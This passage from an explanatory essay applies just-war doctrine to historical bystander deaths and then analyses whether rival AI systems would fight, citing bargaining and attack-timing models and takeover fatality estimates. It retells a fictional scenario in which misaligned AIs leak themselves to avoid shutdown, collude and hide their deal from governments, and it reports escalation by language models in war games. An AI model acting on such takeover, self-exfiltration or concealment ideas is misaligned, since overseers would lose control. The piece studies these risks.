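Grotius applied similar reasoning to a ship full of pirates that also had a few women and children on board. Attackers could fire on it, but only if the good they expected was much greater than the harm to the people they did not mean to kill. The American philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that soldiers must also try to avoid killing civilians, even at greater risk to themselves, because having no wish to kill them is not enough.

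The bombing of Hamburg in 1943 fails the test, because the raids were meant to win the war by making workers' districts uninhabitable. The bombardment of Copenhagen in 1807 also fails, because Britain used the danger to the inhabitants to make the city surrender. Blockade is harder to judge. Civilian deaths are a foreseen side effect if the aim is to deprive soldiers of food and civilians starve because their government feeds the army first, but when a blockade is meant to make civilians so hungry that they demand peace, their suffering is the means. The Allies hoped their blockade in the First World War would both deprive soldiers of food and make civilians demand peace.

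Taking a village's last grain kills the villagers, but an army that does it looks better under this doctrine than it should, because the deaths are not a means to anything the soldiers want. The act is excusable under the doctrine only if the army's need is great enough and it has looked for another way to meet it. Most commanders in the Thirty Years' War would have struggled to show either. The typhus epidemics of 1813 are easier to excuse, up to a point, because nobody knew how the disease spread. But the generals who overruled towns that wanted to keep the sick outside their walls still fail Walzer's requirement.

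Proportionality is the most demanding condition because it applies both to single acts and to the decision to go to war. A government that took it literally would count all the harm to bystanders (e in the bargaining model) and could not justify fighting for a prize worth less than that harm. Defenders of the balance would answer that the real prize in a general war is the independence of many countries, including small ones, and that this independence should be valued very highly.

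Even with a high value, governments would have to decide whose deaths to include. The Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria argued in 1528 that a war is unjust if it benefits one country but harms the world, or Christendom. Few governments fought by this rule. Vattel gave them an easier one by holding an unjust aggressor responsible for all the bloodshed in a war. That is a reasonable judgement on the aggressor, but it lets the other side leave its own victims out of the calculation. A French king at least lost tax revenue when a French peasant died. The East African carriers and the villagers of Bengal died for a victory that mainly benefited other people, and the officials who made the decisions knew that they were dying.

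Even if the balance was worth a great deal, it does not justify many of these deaths, because it did not depend on them. Britain would still have beaten Germany in East Africa if it had fed its carriers properly and given them blankets. It could also have spared ships to take more grain to Bengal in 1943 without losing the war against Japan. In the Napoleonic Wars, a few wooden barracks outside a German town would have cost the allies very little.

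## Would AI systems that balance one another go to war?

If several powerful AI systems existed and none could dominate all the others, their balance of power would be much like that among the great European states. As in Fearon's bargaining model, two of them would fight if they could not find a deal that both preferred to war, or could not trust each other to keep it. AI systems may be worse than states at finding such deals and at trusting each other, because their abilities are hard to measure and can change quickly. But they may be able to make promises in ways that no government can.

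### Whose war would it be?

Some AI systems would act for states or companies. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company Palantir has built military planning tools on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and that the US Department of Defense has tested such models for similar work. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a system that only gives advice can still affect which options a leader sees.

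If AI systems did exactly what their owners told them, a war among the systems would be a war among their owners. Giving two governments obedient AIs would not resolve a dispute between them over territory. Hammond and colleagues add that systems able to settle human disputes might still come into conflict with each other, just as adults who can stop children from fighting have conflicts of their own.

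Other systems might be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their makers did not intend. This can happen because developers train a system by rewarding behaviour and cannot write its goals into it directly. Computing power, electricity and money are useful for almost any goal, so two misaligned systems with different aims could compete for the same data centres. No AI system yet has the power of a state, so arguments about a war between AI systems are forecasts.

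War is an extreme case of conflict, which Hammond and colleagues define as any outcome that could have been better for at least one party without being worse for another. They describe a test in which 15 language models managed shared resources, such as a lake full of fish. The models had no weapons or enemies, but even the best ones kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of cases. They could have done better if they had all taken less.

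### Judging a rival's strength

The philosopher Simon Goldstein (not the Goldstein who reprints Levy's figures) argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that AI and humanity are relatively likely to fight if their goals conflict. He does not discuss wars between AI systems, and only some of his reasons apply to them.

One reason the two sides might go to war is that they may disagree about who would win. Developers often measure an AI system with multiple-choice tests, but nobody knows how to turn a test score into a chance of victory. Training gives a system methods that its developers did not design and cannot fully understand. The system may also behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar conditions, and there have been no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. These difficulties would remain even if both sides were AI systems.

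Goldstein's other reasons for disagreement depend on how humans differ from machines. Biological weapons may be useless against software, machines may decide much faster than people, and people who think of AI as a docile tool may be sure they would beat it. Two AI systems would have more in common, and if developers had trained them on similar data by similar methods, they might judge the same evidence the same way.

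Goldstein accepts that uncertainty alone does not cause war. Suppose fighting would cost each side a tenth of the prize's value. If both think they have a 0.55 chance of winning, each expects war to yield 0.45 of that value after costs, so an even split satisfies both. Disagreement rules out a deal only if the two estimates add up to more than 1 plus the total cost of fighting, or 1.2 in this example. Two AI systems that were equally unsure could therefore agree, unless one of them bluffed. Bluffing might work unusually well, because a rival would find it hard to check.

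### Sudden shifts in power

Goldstein also expects AI's chance of winning to keep rising, partly because language models improve by predictable amounts as developers add data and computing power. A rival whose odds are getting worse has a reason to attack early. This is a stronger reason for war between AI and humanity than for war between AI systems, because if all the systems improve at about the same rate, the balance among them stays roughly the same.

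Sudden gains are more dangerous than gradual ones. Researchers have found that some abilities appear abruptly as models get larger, and a system that helped design its successor could improve faster and faster. In Powell's example, where war destroys a fifth of the prize, the declining side attacks if its rival's chance of winning will rise by more than 0.25. A state usually needs years of building factories or training soldiers to gain that much, but an AI system might do it in one training run. If the same rise came in small steps, no single step would be worth a war, and the two sides could adjust their deal after each one.

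A preventive attack can have a narrower aim than conquest. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from building nuclear weapons. A government, or an AI system with access to weapons, could similarly attack a data centre to stop a rival from developing a threatening AI system.

Some peace deals would shift the balance of power. Goldstein cites the Golan Heights, high ground that gives a military advantage to whoever holds it. Computing power would pose the same problem for AI systems. If one system hands over a tenth of its chips to keep the peace, its rival can use them to improve and then demand more. This makes chips harder to bargain over than money, and they are probably what the systems would want most.

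Goldstein proposes measuring AI abilities better and limiting how fast they grow. Both would also help with rival AI systems, as long as each side could check that the other was keeping to the limit.

### Could the first system win before a balance exists?

AI systems can balance one another only if more than one of them survives. In a draft paper, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask when the first system able to attack its rivals would disable them all. If it did, the result would be what they call a unipolar outcome, a future shaped by one dominant AI system. In a multipolar outcome, several systems survive and none can dominate the rest.

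Their simplest model has two systems, a leader and a follower. It uses three lengths of time:

- Attack time (AT) is how long the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack once it is capable of one.
- Lag time (LT) is how far the follower's development is behind the leader's.
- Defence time (DT) is how long the follower needs to set up a defence once it is capable of one.

Counting from the day the leader can act, its attack comes after a time AT and the follower's defence is ready after LT + DT. The leader therefore wins outright if AT < LT + DT. In the model, both systems take equally long to become capable, so that time does not affect the result.

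The paper gives one case of each outcome. The table treats its numbers as days.

| Case | Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Leader attacks | Follower's defence ready | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large lead | 60 | 6 | 3 | Day 6 | Day 63 | Unipolar |
| Small lead, slow attack | 15 | 30 | 3 | Day 30 | Day 18 | Multipolar |

These figures are averages, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also let each time vary around its average, with a standard deviation of one to three days. The leader is then almost certain to win in the first case and has about a 0.3 per cent chance of winning in the second. With the second case's attack and defence times, the leader would need a lead of more than 27 days.

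Nobody knows the real values. If many companies are close behind the leader, the lag should be short, but a sudden breakthrough could lengthen it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think attackers may have the advantage in computer security when both sides have invested little. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each find one at random. The defender has only a 1 in 100 chance of having found the same one. A defender with enough resources to find and fix nearly all the flaws would be much safer.

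The simple model also assumes that the leader will attack if it can. In a later version, the leader compares the values of victory (V), a failed attack (F) and leaving its rival alone (N). It attacks if its chance of success is greater than (N − F)/(V − F). If victory is worth 10, leaving the rival alone 5 and failure 4, a chance of 17 per cent is enough. If failure is instead worth −20, because other systems would retaliate, the leader needs a chance of more than 83 per cent.

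More rivals also make an attack less attractive. A leader with a 90 per cent chance of disabling any one rival would have only a 59 per cent chance of disabling all five of its rivals, if the outcomes were independent. A system that does not know whether it is ahead has another reason to defend itself, because a rival may strike first.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore want systems to be less sure of one another's abilities, while Goldstein's own paper recommends measuring abilities better. The advice differs because the joint paper assumes that the systems cannot bargain. Ignorance of a rival's abilities makes an attack riskier when no deal is possible, but it makes a deal harder to find when one exists. Reducing what rivals know about one another would therefore be dangerous unless bargaining had no chance of working.

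The model treats a completed defence as permanent and considers only one round of decisions. Real rivals could improve their weapons and attack again. A multipolar outcome in the model means only that the first attack failed or never came. The systems might then remain at peace or fight for years.

### Inspection, binding promises and mergers

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave bargaining out because, they argue, a follower gains nothing by making concessions if the leader can take them and attack later anyway. But they admit that a leader with much to gain from trade might keep an agreement.

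AI systems might also solve the commitment problem in ways that states cannot. A government can't directly observe a rival leader's intentions, but one AI system might be able to inspect another's code, or run a copy of it to see what it would do. Game theorists have studied simple programs that read one another's code before acting. For example, a program could cooperate only if its opponent's code was identical to its own. If both sides used that program, both would cooperate, and neither could gain by changing its code, because the other would detect the change and stop cooperating.

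Hammond and colleagues say that many results of this kind are still theoretical. Modern AI systems contain billions of numbers that even their developers struggle to interpret, so a copy may be hard to judge. A system would also have to prove that the copy it showed was the one controlling its weapons, and that it had no others. More capable systems might be better at inspection, but also at hiding things.

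Similar systems might cooperate even without inspection. Some decision theorists argue that an agent facing a near copy of itself should cooperate, because it should expect the copy to make the same choice. This argument doesn't apply to systems that reason differently, and philosophers dispute it even for copies.

The ability to make binding promises can also cause harm, because a system that can bind itself to keep the peace can also bind itself to carry out a threat. Two systems that had both promised never to give way could end up in a war that neither wanted. Inspection has fewer drawbacks, at least when each system can inspect the other.

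Two AI systems could go further than any treaty by merging into a joint successor that served both their goals. Neither would then have to fear the other. They would have to agree on how much weight to give each goal, and each would have to check that the successor had the agreed goals. Developers cannot yet reliably check the goals of their own systems. Even so, a merger or a treaty with thorough inspection could remove the main reasons for war, and AI systems need not repeat the failures of European governments.

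### A scenario in which the AIs make a deal

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario that includes both a merger and a treaty. It is not evidence, but it shows how its writers think such bargaining could work. They set most of it in 2027, though they say this is not their median forecast for superhuman AI.

In the story, an American company's system, Agent-4, develops goals that conflict with its makers' goals. It expects them to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. China's leading system, Deep-1, is also misaligned, and the two form a joint entity of many copies of each. They trust each other because neither can take power alone. Deep-1 learns from Agent-4 and becomes the much stronger Deep-2.

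The American government shuts Agent-4 down, but Agent-4 leaks itself onto the internet and offers to help other governments. More than a dozen accept. Some put it in charge of drones and missiles, and it breaks into the military software of others. It also works with terrorist groups to make dangerous viruses. Agent-4 and Deep-2 still put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent, and they expect to fall behind Elara-3, an American system that is loyal to humans.

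In December, Iranian drones strike an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure, while Russia and China warn that further AI development could justify a nuclear response. The Americans go no further, on Elara-3's advice. Human governments do the open fighting, but Agent-4 and Deep-2 have encouraged it, hoping that a larger war would weaken humanity's defences.

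When the larger war doesn't break out, Deep-2 and Agent-4 contact Elara-3, and the three agree to divide the universe. Deep-2 will get half of space and Agent-4 a quarter. Elara-3 will look after the last quarter for the United States and its allies, and will also keep the Earth. The American side would probably have won a war, so these terms are worse than its strength justifies. Elara-3 accepts them partly because it cares about the people a war would kill, and such concern is a disadvantage in the bargaining model too.

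The three systems then design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal, but the special chips it needs will take nearly a year to make. Meanwhile, governments shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power, inspectors watch the rest, and the United States uses mass surveillance to search for hidden weapons. The economy is in disarray. Most people know only about a public arms control treaty, because Agent-4 and Deep-2 hide the rest of the deal from the governments that use them.

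Humanity survives and becomes rich, but it permanently loses three-quarters of space. The American-led side later overthrows China's government and other authoritarian regimes. The scenario gives no death toll for the December strikes, though it mentions four hospital patients who died earlier because another AI system had removed a safety check.

AI Futures Project notes that the deal could just as plausibly collapse into a world war, and that the writer chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped with the scenario, found the events a little too fast and too optimistic. The story also depends on Consensus-1 working as its designers intend, and even the AIs in the story are not entirely sure that it does.

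### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models play the leaders of eight invented rival nations. Hammond and colleagues report that all five models tested escalated, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available. In rare cases, arms races ended in nuclear use. Those models are now old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. In each game, the two players led nuclear-armed powers loosely based on those of the Cold War. Every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose their actual move from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

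The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column shows GPT-5.2 reaching all-out war twice, but both times the simulation's accident rule had replaced its choice with a more extreme one. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

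Eight of the options were concessions, from a minor one to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one, although losing models sometimes reduced their violence. This would be a serious weakness in real bargaining. If neither side will accept less than it already has, they can avoid war only when both prefer the existing division to fighting. Nuclear threats did not help much either. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

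Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But only particular scenarios had deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios' other features.

Payne also found preventive reasoning in every game about rising and declining powers. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because at least one of these scenarios included a warning to the rising side that its opportunity might not come again, so the models may have been repeating reasoning they were given. There were also only 21 games, accidents occurred in 86 per cent of them, and no model lost anything real by starting a war.

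Jensen and colleagues ran a much larger test with a simpler design. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. Changing the countries and some of the wording produced 9,514 questions, and eight models answered each question five times. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM). Most of these answers were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

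Payne's figures for nuclear use are much higher partly because he counted whole games, which lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 1.9 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 26 per cent of games that long, still far below the 64 to 86 per cent he found. The rest of the difference could come from the models, the scenarios or the pressure of an opponent who also escalates. Jensen and colleagues asked single multiple-choice questions, so their models never had to respond to a rival's moves.

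They also found that five attempts at the same escalation question all gave the same answer only 43 per cent of the time, and that seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models played a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons and launching them won outright. When the earlier moves stayed the same and only the language changed, some of the models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, according to Jensen and colleagues.

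These experiments are a reason not to rely on language models for advice in a crisis. They are much weaker evidence about systems with goals of their own, since a choice that changes with the language of the question is unlikely to come from a stable goal.

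## How could a war among AI systems kill people whom neither side targets?

AI systems at war with one another would probably attack computers, electricity supplies and copies of software. They might have less interest in killing civilians than most European armies had. But people live beside data centres, use the same power grids as AI systems, and need air, water and farmland that the fighting could ruin. They could therefore die as most bystanders did in the Thirty Years' War, from the side effects of the fighting. No war among AI systems has happened, so the case that one could kill bystanders rests on theoretical arguments, one well-measured cyberattack and a few recent strikes on data centres.

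### What a few days' delay would cost

Suppose a single misaligned AI system has taken over the world and wants as much energy and material as it can get. It builds factories and power plants as fast as possible, and their heat and pollution make the Earth unlivable. Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, guesses that building slowly enough to keep people alive would delay the system by about a month. If it expects to use the resources of many stars for a billion years, it would lose one month out of twelve billion. Christiano estimates that killing everyone would increase its resources by between a trillionth and a billionth, so it would spare people if it cared about them even slightly.

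An AI system loses much more by delaying if it has a rival. A few days' delay hardly changes the total that all AI systems can eventually obtain, but it can greatly change each system's share. Christiano made this argument in an online exchange with Nate Soares, who had written that an AI indifferent to humanity would destroy it. Christiano thought that if humanity died after an AI takeover, the most likely reason would be conflict between powerful AI systems, which might have to build fast or seize resources from people to win.

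A system that pauses its growth to protect people falls behind a rival that keeps growing. In a simple example, two systems start with equal industries that grow at the same steady rate, and only one pauses. The table gives that system's share of their combined industry after the pause.

| Time an industry takes to double | Share after a 3-day pause | Share after a 30-day pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 49.9% | 48.6% |
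| 30 days | 48% | 33% |
| 10 days | 45% | 11% |
| 3 days | 33% | 0.1% |

If industries double every three days, a system that pauses for three days loses a third of what it would have had. Christiano says a system without rivals would lose at most a billionth, so the loss in this race is more than 300 million times as large. A system willing to give up a millionth of its resources for humanity would spare people if it had no rivals, but would let them die in this race. The loss is even larger if the system with the smaller industry then loses the war.

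The argument depends on extremely fast growth. The world economy now takes more than twenty years to double, and at that speed neither pause would matter. The argument also depends on the two systems failing to agree. If both paused for three days, they would stay level, and they could spare humanity and lose almost nothing. The danger from haste is therefore a commitment problem, and anything that lets AI systems check whether others are keeping their promises would reduce it.

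Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar exception in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks slight concern for people would usually be enough to stop AI industry from killing them, because sparing them would probably delay its expansion by less than a month. Slight concern might not be enough if several AI systems were in a massive industrial race, could not coordinate, and would each lose a substantial share of resources by sparing people. Some of the systems might not want to expand quickly, but the expansion would still happen unless they reached an agreement with the others or fought them.

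An AI system that cared slightly about humans might also protect less than people would hope. Greenblatt notes that such a system could keep humans alive in a shelter while it boiled the oceans.

Human governments could create the same pressure before any AI system has taken over. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) compares an AI arms race to overfishing, in which a fisher who sees the stock collapsing can save very little of it by stopping alone. It also describes a hypothetical great-power war in which leaders must decide how much autonomy to give their AI systems. They see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of the systems, but they are certain to lose the war if the enemy grants more autonomy and they don't. Many leaders would accept that risk. People in neutral countries would face the same risk and gain nothing from the victory.

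Soares replied to Christiano that he did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could more easily gain a decisive lead. If he is right, the race ends quickly and haste matters less, though he still expects an indifferent winner to kill everyone. The disagreement depends on the same lead, attack and defence times as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model does.

### NotPetya and the systems that people share

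In June 2017, malware later named NotPetya wiped computers in Ukrainian government offices and businesses, then spread around the world. The American and British governments blamed Russia, which "categorically" denied responsibility, according to DW. The White House said the Russian military launched the attack as part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine, and called it "reckless and indiscriminate". If that is correct, firms in dozens of industries were bystanders in a conflict between two states.

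The shipping company Maersk lost $300 million, and ports closed in several parts of the world. CNN (2018) also lists the drugmaker Merck, the food company Mondelez and the delivery company FedEx among the victims. The Irregular Warfare Initiative added up the losses companies had disclosed and got $4.9 billion, nearly half the usual estimate for the whole attack.

Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that the security firm ESET put 80 per cent of the damage in Ukraine. That figure probably describes where the infected computers were rather than where the financial losses fell. Most of the companies' $4.9 billion in losses fell on multinational firms based outside Ukraine. If that sum were only a fifth of the total, the attack would have cost almost $25 billion, more than twice the usual estimate. An attack can therefore hit mostly its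 intended country and still do much of its financial harm elsewhere.

The harm also reached firms whose own computers kept working. *Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023) traced the losses from the companies NotPetya hit to their customers. These knock-on effects multiplied the initial fall in profits fourfold. Customers with few alternative suppliers lost the most, while cash reserves and bank loans helped firms get through. Mount Lebanon in 1915 was like a customer with no other supplier and no credit.

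NotPetya's losses were measured in money, which is little help in estimating how many people a larger attack would kill. Hospitals, water pumps and food warehouses also depend on computers and electricity. Most can manage without them for hours or days, so the death toll would depend on how long the damage lasted and whether help could come from elsewhere. After a local failure, neighbouring regions can send generators, food and engineers. If two AI systems attacked each other's computers on every continent, there might be no undamaged region to send help.

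An attacker could choose a more precise weapon. Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment and was discovered in 2010, infected computers in many countries, but its writers had designed it to damage only a particular kind of equipment. AI systems might be able to build weapons at least as selective. They would have a selfish reason to do so, since a program that spreads uncontrollably could also damage its owner.

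Precise weapons work best against a target that stays in one place. An AI system can copy itself, and a system at war would have good reason to hide copies on ordinary computers, including those of companies and hospitals. To be sure of winning, its rival would then have to search or disable every computer that might hold a copy. Even with a precise weapon, the rival might shut down much of what people depend on.

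### Strikes on data centres

In March 2026, during the Iran war, Iranian drones struck two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone came down near one in Bahrain. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) describes structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting. Other Amazon centres can usually take over from one that fails, and the disruption was local. Mike Chapple, an IT professor, warned that losing several centres in the same area could leave too little capacity for all the work. Six months later, Amazon's centres in both countries were still offline, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

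Some strategists expect states to attack data centres in order to hold back a rival's AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that no great power will sit still while another builds an AI system vastly better than humans. The rival might keep control of the system and use it to dominate everyone, or lose control of it, and either result would threaten the others' survival. They would therefore sabotage the project, and fear of sabotage should discourage anyone from attempting it. The three call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They describe a series of increasingly serious steps:

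- spying on the developers
- secret sabotage that spoils the training of a system or steals it
- open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that serve them
- physical attacks on the same targets
- attacks on many data centres at once, or threats against things that have nothing to do with AI

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, and they want states to get better at cyberattacks so that they can avoid physical ones. They consider defence unpromising because no one can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and an underground one would take three to five times as long to build and could push the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. They propose that rivals make clear in advance how they would respond to each step, and that they allow inspections so that an attacker can tell a dangerous project from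 a centre that runs ordinary public services. AI systems might eventually carry out these inspections without revealing secrets.

They also recommend building large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. This would protect people from explosions, but would do less for any town served by the same power plant as a data centre. Power plants appear in two of the five steps. Bystanders would be safer if the remote data centres also had their own power supply.

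Building data centres far from people has a drawback. A government that cares about bystanders treats their likely deaths as a reason not to attack, so it is more willing to attack a data centre it can destroy without killing anyone. Remote siting probably still saves lives on balance, because concern for foreign civilians has rarely stopped a government that thought its survival was at stake. If a strike led to nuclear war, siting would make little difference, since most of the victims could die of hunger in other countries.

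*Superintelligence Strategy* deals with states that attack AI projects. AI systems fighting for themselves or for states might go through the same steps much faster. Hammond and colleagues warn that handing decisions to AI agents could increase both the speed and scale of conflict. Faster wars could help bystanders, because the famines of the world wars took years to develop. But relief also takes time. Occupied Greece waited more than a year for Britain to let wheat through its blockade, and two AI systems might finish fighting before anyone could negotiate an exception for food or medicine. Repairing the damage would still take months, as it has in the Gulf.

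AI systems might protect people whose work they need. Humans build and repair data centres and keep the power plants running, so an AI system that lost its workers could lose the war. Greenblatt adds that a system trying to take power might kill fewer people to keep human allies for a time. But each side would need only its own workers, as a prince needed only his own peasants, and even they would be safe only until machines could replace them.

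### Limits that depend on having something to lose

Governments often keep a war limited without signing an agreement. In his paper on war between AI and humanity, Goldstein models the choice of whether to keep a war limited as a game. The table gives one side's result for each combination of choices, and the other side's results mirror these.

| | The other side limits the war | The other side fights a total war |
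|---|---|---|
| Limit the war | 0.4 | 0 |
| Fight a total war | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Each side does best if both hold back, but a side that holds back alone gets nothing. With these numbers, a side does better by holding back only if it thinks its enemy is more than 50 per cent likely to hold back too. Both therefore need a limit that both can see and that each expects the other to respect. The economist Thomas Schelling called such limits focal points. They can be a coastline, the difference between nuclear and other weapons, or the difference between soldiers and civilians.

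These limits hold more easily when both sides could suffer in the same way. In 1962 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that the United States should aim at an enemy's forces and spare its civilians, to give the enemy the strongest possible reason to spare American cities. Each country had reason to spare the other's civilians because its own could be killed in return.

Goldstein thinks a war between AI and humanity might lack any such arrangement. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory of their own, so humans could not offer to spare them in return. They also cannot catch diseases, so they have less reason to respect a ban on biological weapons. Some data centres are in cities, so attacking them would also kill people nearby.

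His argument needs changing for a war between two AI systems, because they would resemble each other. Both would need chips and electricity, so they might agree to leave certain power stations alone, which would also protect the people who used those stations. But neither system would have the same reason to protect farms, clean water or hospitals, because neither would need them.

The risk to bystanders also depends heavily on whether the AI systems fight for governments or for themselves. Systems that obeyed governments would be fighting for states with cities and civilians to protect, so those states would still have reasons for restraint. That restraint could fail, as it did in the Second World War, when Britain and Germany were cautious about bombing cities at first but later abandoned that caution. Systems that acted for themselves would have no population to protect, so they would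 lack this reason to hold back.

Goldstein suggests creating the missing similarities between AI systems and humans. People could give AI systems a territory, perhaps Antarctica, or physical bodies, or a clear division between military and civilian systems. He also borrows an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1955 proposed publishing a list of penalties for acts of war. For each human city it destroyed, the AI side might lose a specified group of computers. Such a list works only if someone is strong enough to enforce it, and in a war among systems more powerful than any human army, the enforcer would have to be another AI.

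Humans might find protectors, as the Greeks did, among AI systems that fear one another. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that a system that tried to exterminate humanity would probably fail if it had rivals, since some of them might expect human extinction to help their competitors more than themselves. This seems plausible as a defence against an open plan to kill everyone, but it is weaker against incidental deaths, because the protector would have to notice damage that nobody had announced, trace it to a particular rival, and divert forces from its own war to stop it.

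The same paper suggests that an AI might deal with its rivals before it attacked humans. That would delay a deliberate attack on humans, but bystanders can also die because a combatant gives priority to its main enemy. During the Bengal famine of 1943, Britain's War Cabinet kept its ships for other operations, although it was not attacking Bengal.

### Systems that are deadly only in combination

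Developers usually test AI systems one at a time. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, point out that a war between AI systems could make the world impossible for humans to live in, and that the danger would come from the two systems combined. Suppose that farming fails once industry gives off more than 100 units of heat, and that each of two systems would produce 60 units at full effort. A careful test of either system alone would find it safe. In a war, both would run at full effort and produce 120 units, and farming would fail.

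Critch and Krueger distinguish several ways a war among AI systems could kill people whom neither side targets. The systems' developers might be at war themselves and fail to coordinate. One developer might realise that the war would leave no survivors and continue anyway. Or the developers might not have expected their systems to fight, or to fight so intensely.

One argument is that a war among AI systems could kill people whom neither side targets because humans are fragile. People need air of the right composition and pressure, liquid water, a narrow range of temperatures, low radiation and complicated food, whereas machines already work on the sea floor, in space and on Mars. Any one change to the Earth may be unlikely to kill everyone, but there are many changes that could. If human life depended on 20 conditions, and a war had an independent 3 per cent chance of ruining each, it would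 have about a 46 per cent chance of ruining at least one.

The argument is less convincing where it compares the result of powerful AI to a randomly chosen planet, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable. AI systems would start on a planet that suits people, with equipment that people built to work there. Fighting would not change every condition at once, and some changes would harm the machines too. Critch and Krueger accept that coordinated work on safety could lower the risk, but they add that nobody has a theory good enough to tell how much work would suffice.

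They suggest watching for the first signs of violence between systems. Developers who were warned could recall their systems, though this works only if the systems still obey. "Peacekeeping" AI systems might also step in to stop the fighting. A peacekeeper would have to be stronger than both fighters, or at least able to make further fighting pointless, and it would have to arrive before the damage became permanent.

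### How many people might die?

Nobody has published a careful estimate of deaths in a war among AI systems. The closest figures are guesses about deaths if misaligned AI took over the world, and a takeover could happen with or without such a war. Christiano thought a takeover was about as likely as not to involve billions of deaths.

Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would kill about 50 per cent of people on average, with a 25 per cent chance of human extinction. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. He attributes 15 percentage points of the extinction risk to industrial expansion, 4 to a wish to kill people or alter them so drastically that it amounts to killing them, and about 5 to the takeover itself, which might be easier with fewer people alive. In the 75 per cent of cases where humanity survives, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average,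 which adds another 26 percentage points and brings the total to roughly half.

His average hides a wide range of outcomes, and John Clark Levin, who has written a reply, thinks results near the middle are unlikely. Levin expects AI to kill either very few people or almost everyone:

| Outcome | Levin's chance |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant kept alive without power | 29% |
| AI kills between 1% and 99% of people | 8% |
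| AI kills less than 1% of people | 63% |

These chances seem to include futures without a takeover. If a takeover occurs, Levin expects about 89 per cent of people to die. The figures are consistent if the first two rows are the takeovers and half of humanity dies on average in the second row.

Levin's main reason is that people would not wait to die as a side effect. If they saw that the oceans were about to boil, they would fight, and they would either win early or become a threat that the AI had to remove. He also argues that societies tend to hold out and then collapse. Hospitals keep deaths low in an epidemic until too many patients arrive, and an army protects civilians until it loses. He notes that most airliner accidents kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

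The history of general wars is some evidence against a sharp division. The German lands lost perhaps a third of their people in the Thirty Years' War, and the survivors did not all fight to the end; they fled, paid and hid. But the armies of the 1630s depended on those people for food and could not have killed them all even if they had tried. An AI system with its own factories would have neither limitation. Levin's argument also applies better to deliberate killing than to incidental death, since people may not recognise a slow change in the climate or the food supply in time to resist it.

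Much of the disagreement is about whether misaligned AI would care about people at all. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that it would be at least slightly motivated to keep humans alive. It might value human survival in itself, or it might keep people alive because aliens or other distant beings might reward it for doing so. A reader who commented on his notes could not put the chance above 10 to 15 per cent.

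Even on Greenblatt's assumptions, a war among AI systems could make mass death from industrial expansion much more likely. He puts the chance that such expansion kills a large share of humanity at about 25 per cent, mainly because slight concern for people would usually be enough to prevent it. He gives only a 30 per cent chance that AI would care enough to give up more than a thousandth of its resources. If a race between rivals meant that only this stronger concern protected people, the chance of mass death from industrial expansion could rise from 25 per cent towards 70. If AI industry grew slowly, or the rivals agreed to slow down together, sparing people would still take few resources, and 25 per cent would be the better guess.

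## Is a balance among AI systems still safer for humans than a single dominant system?

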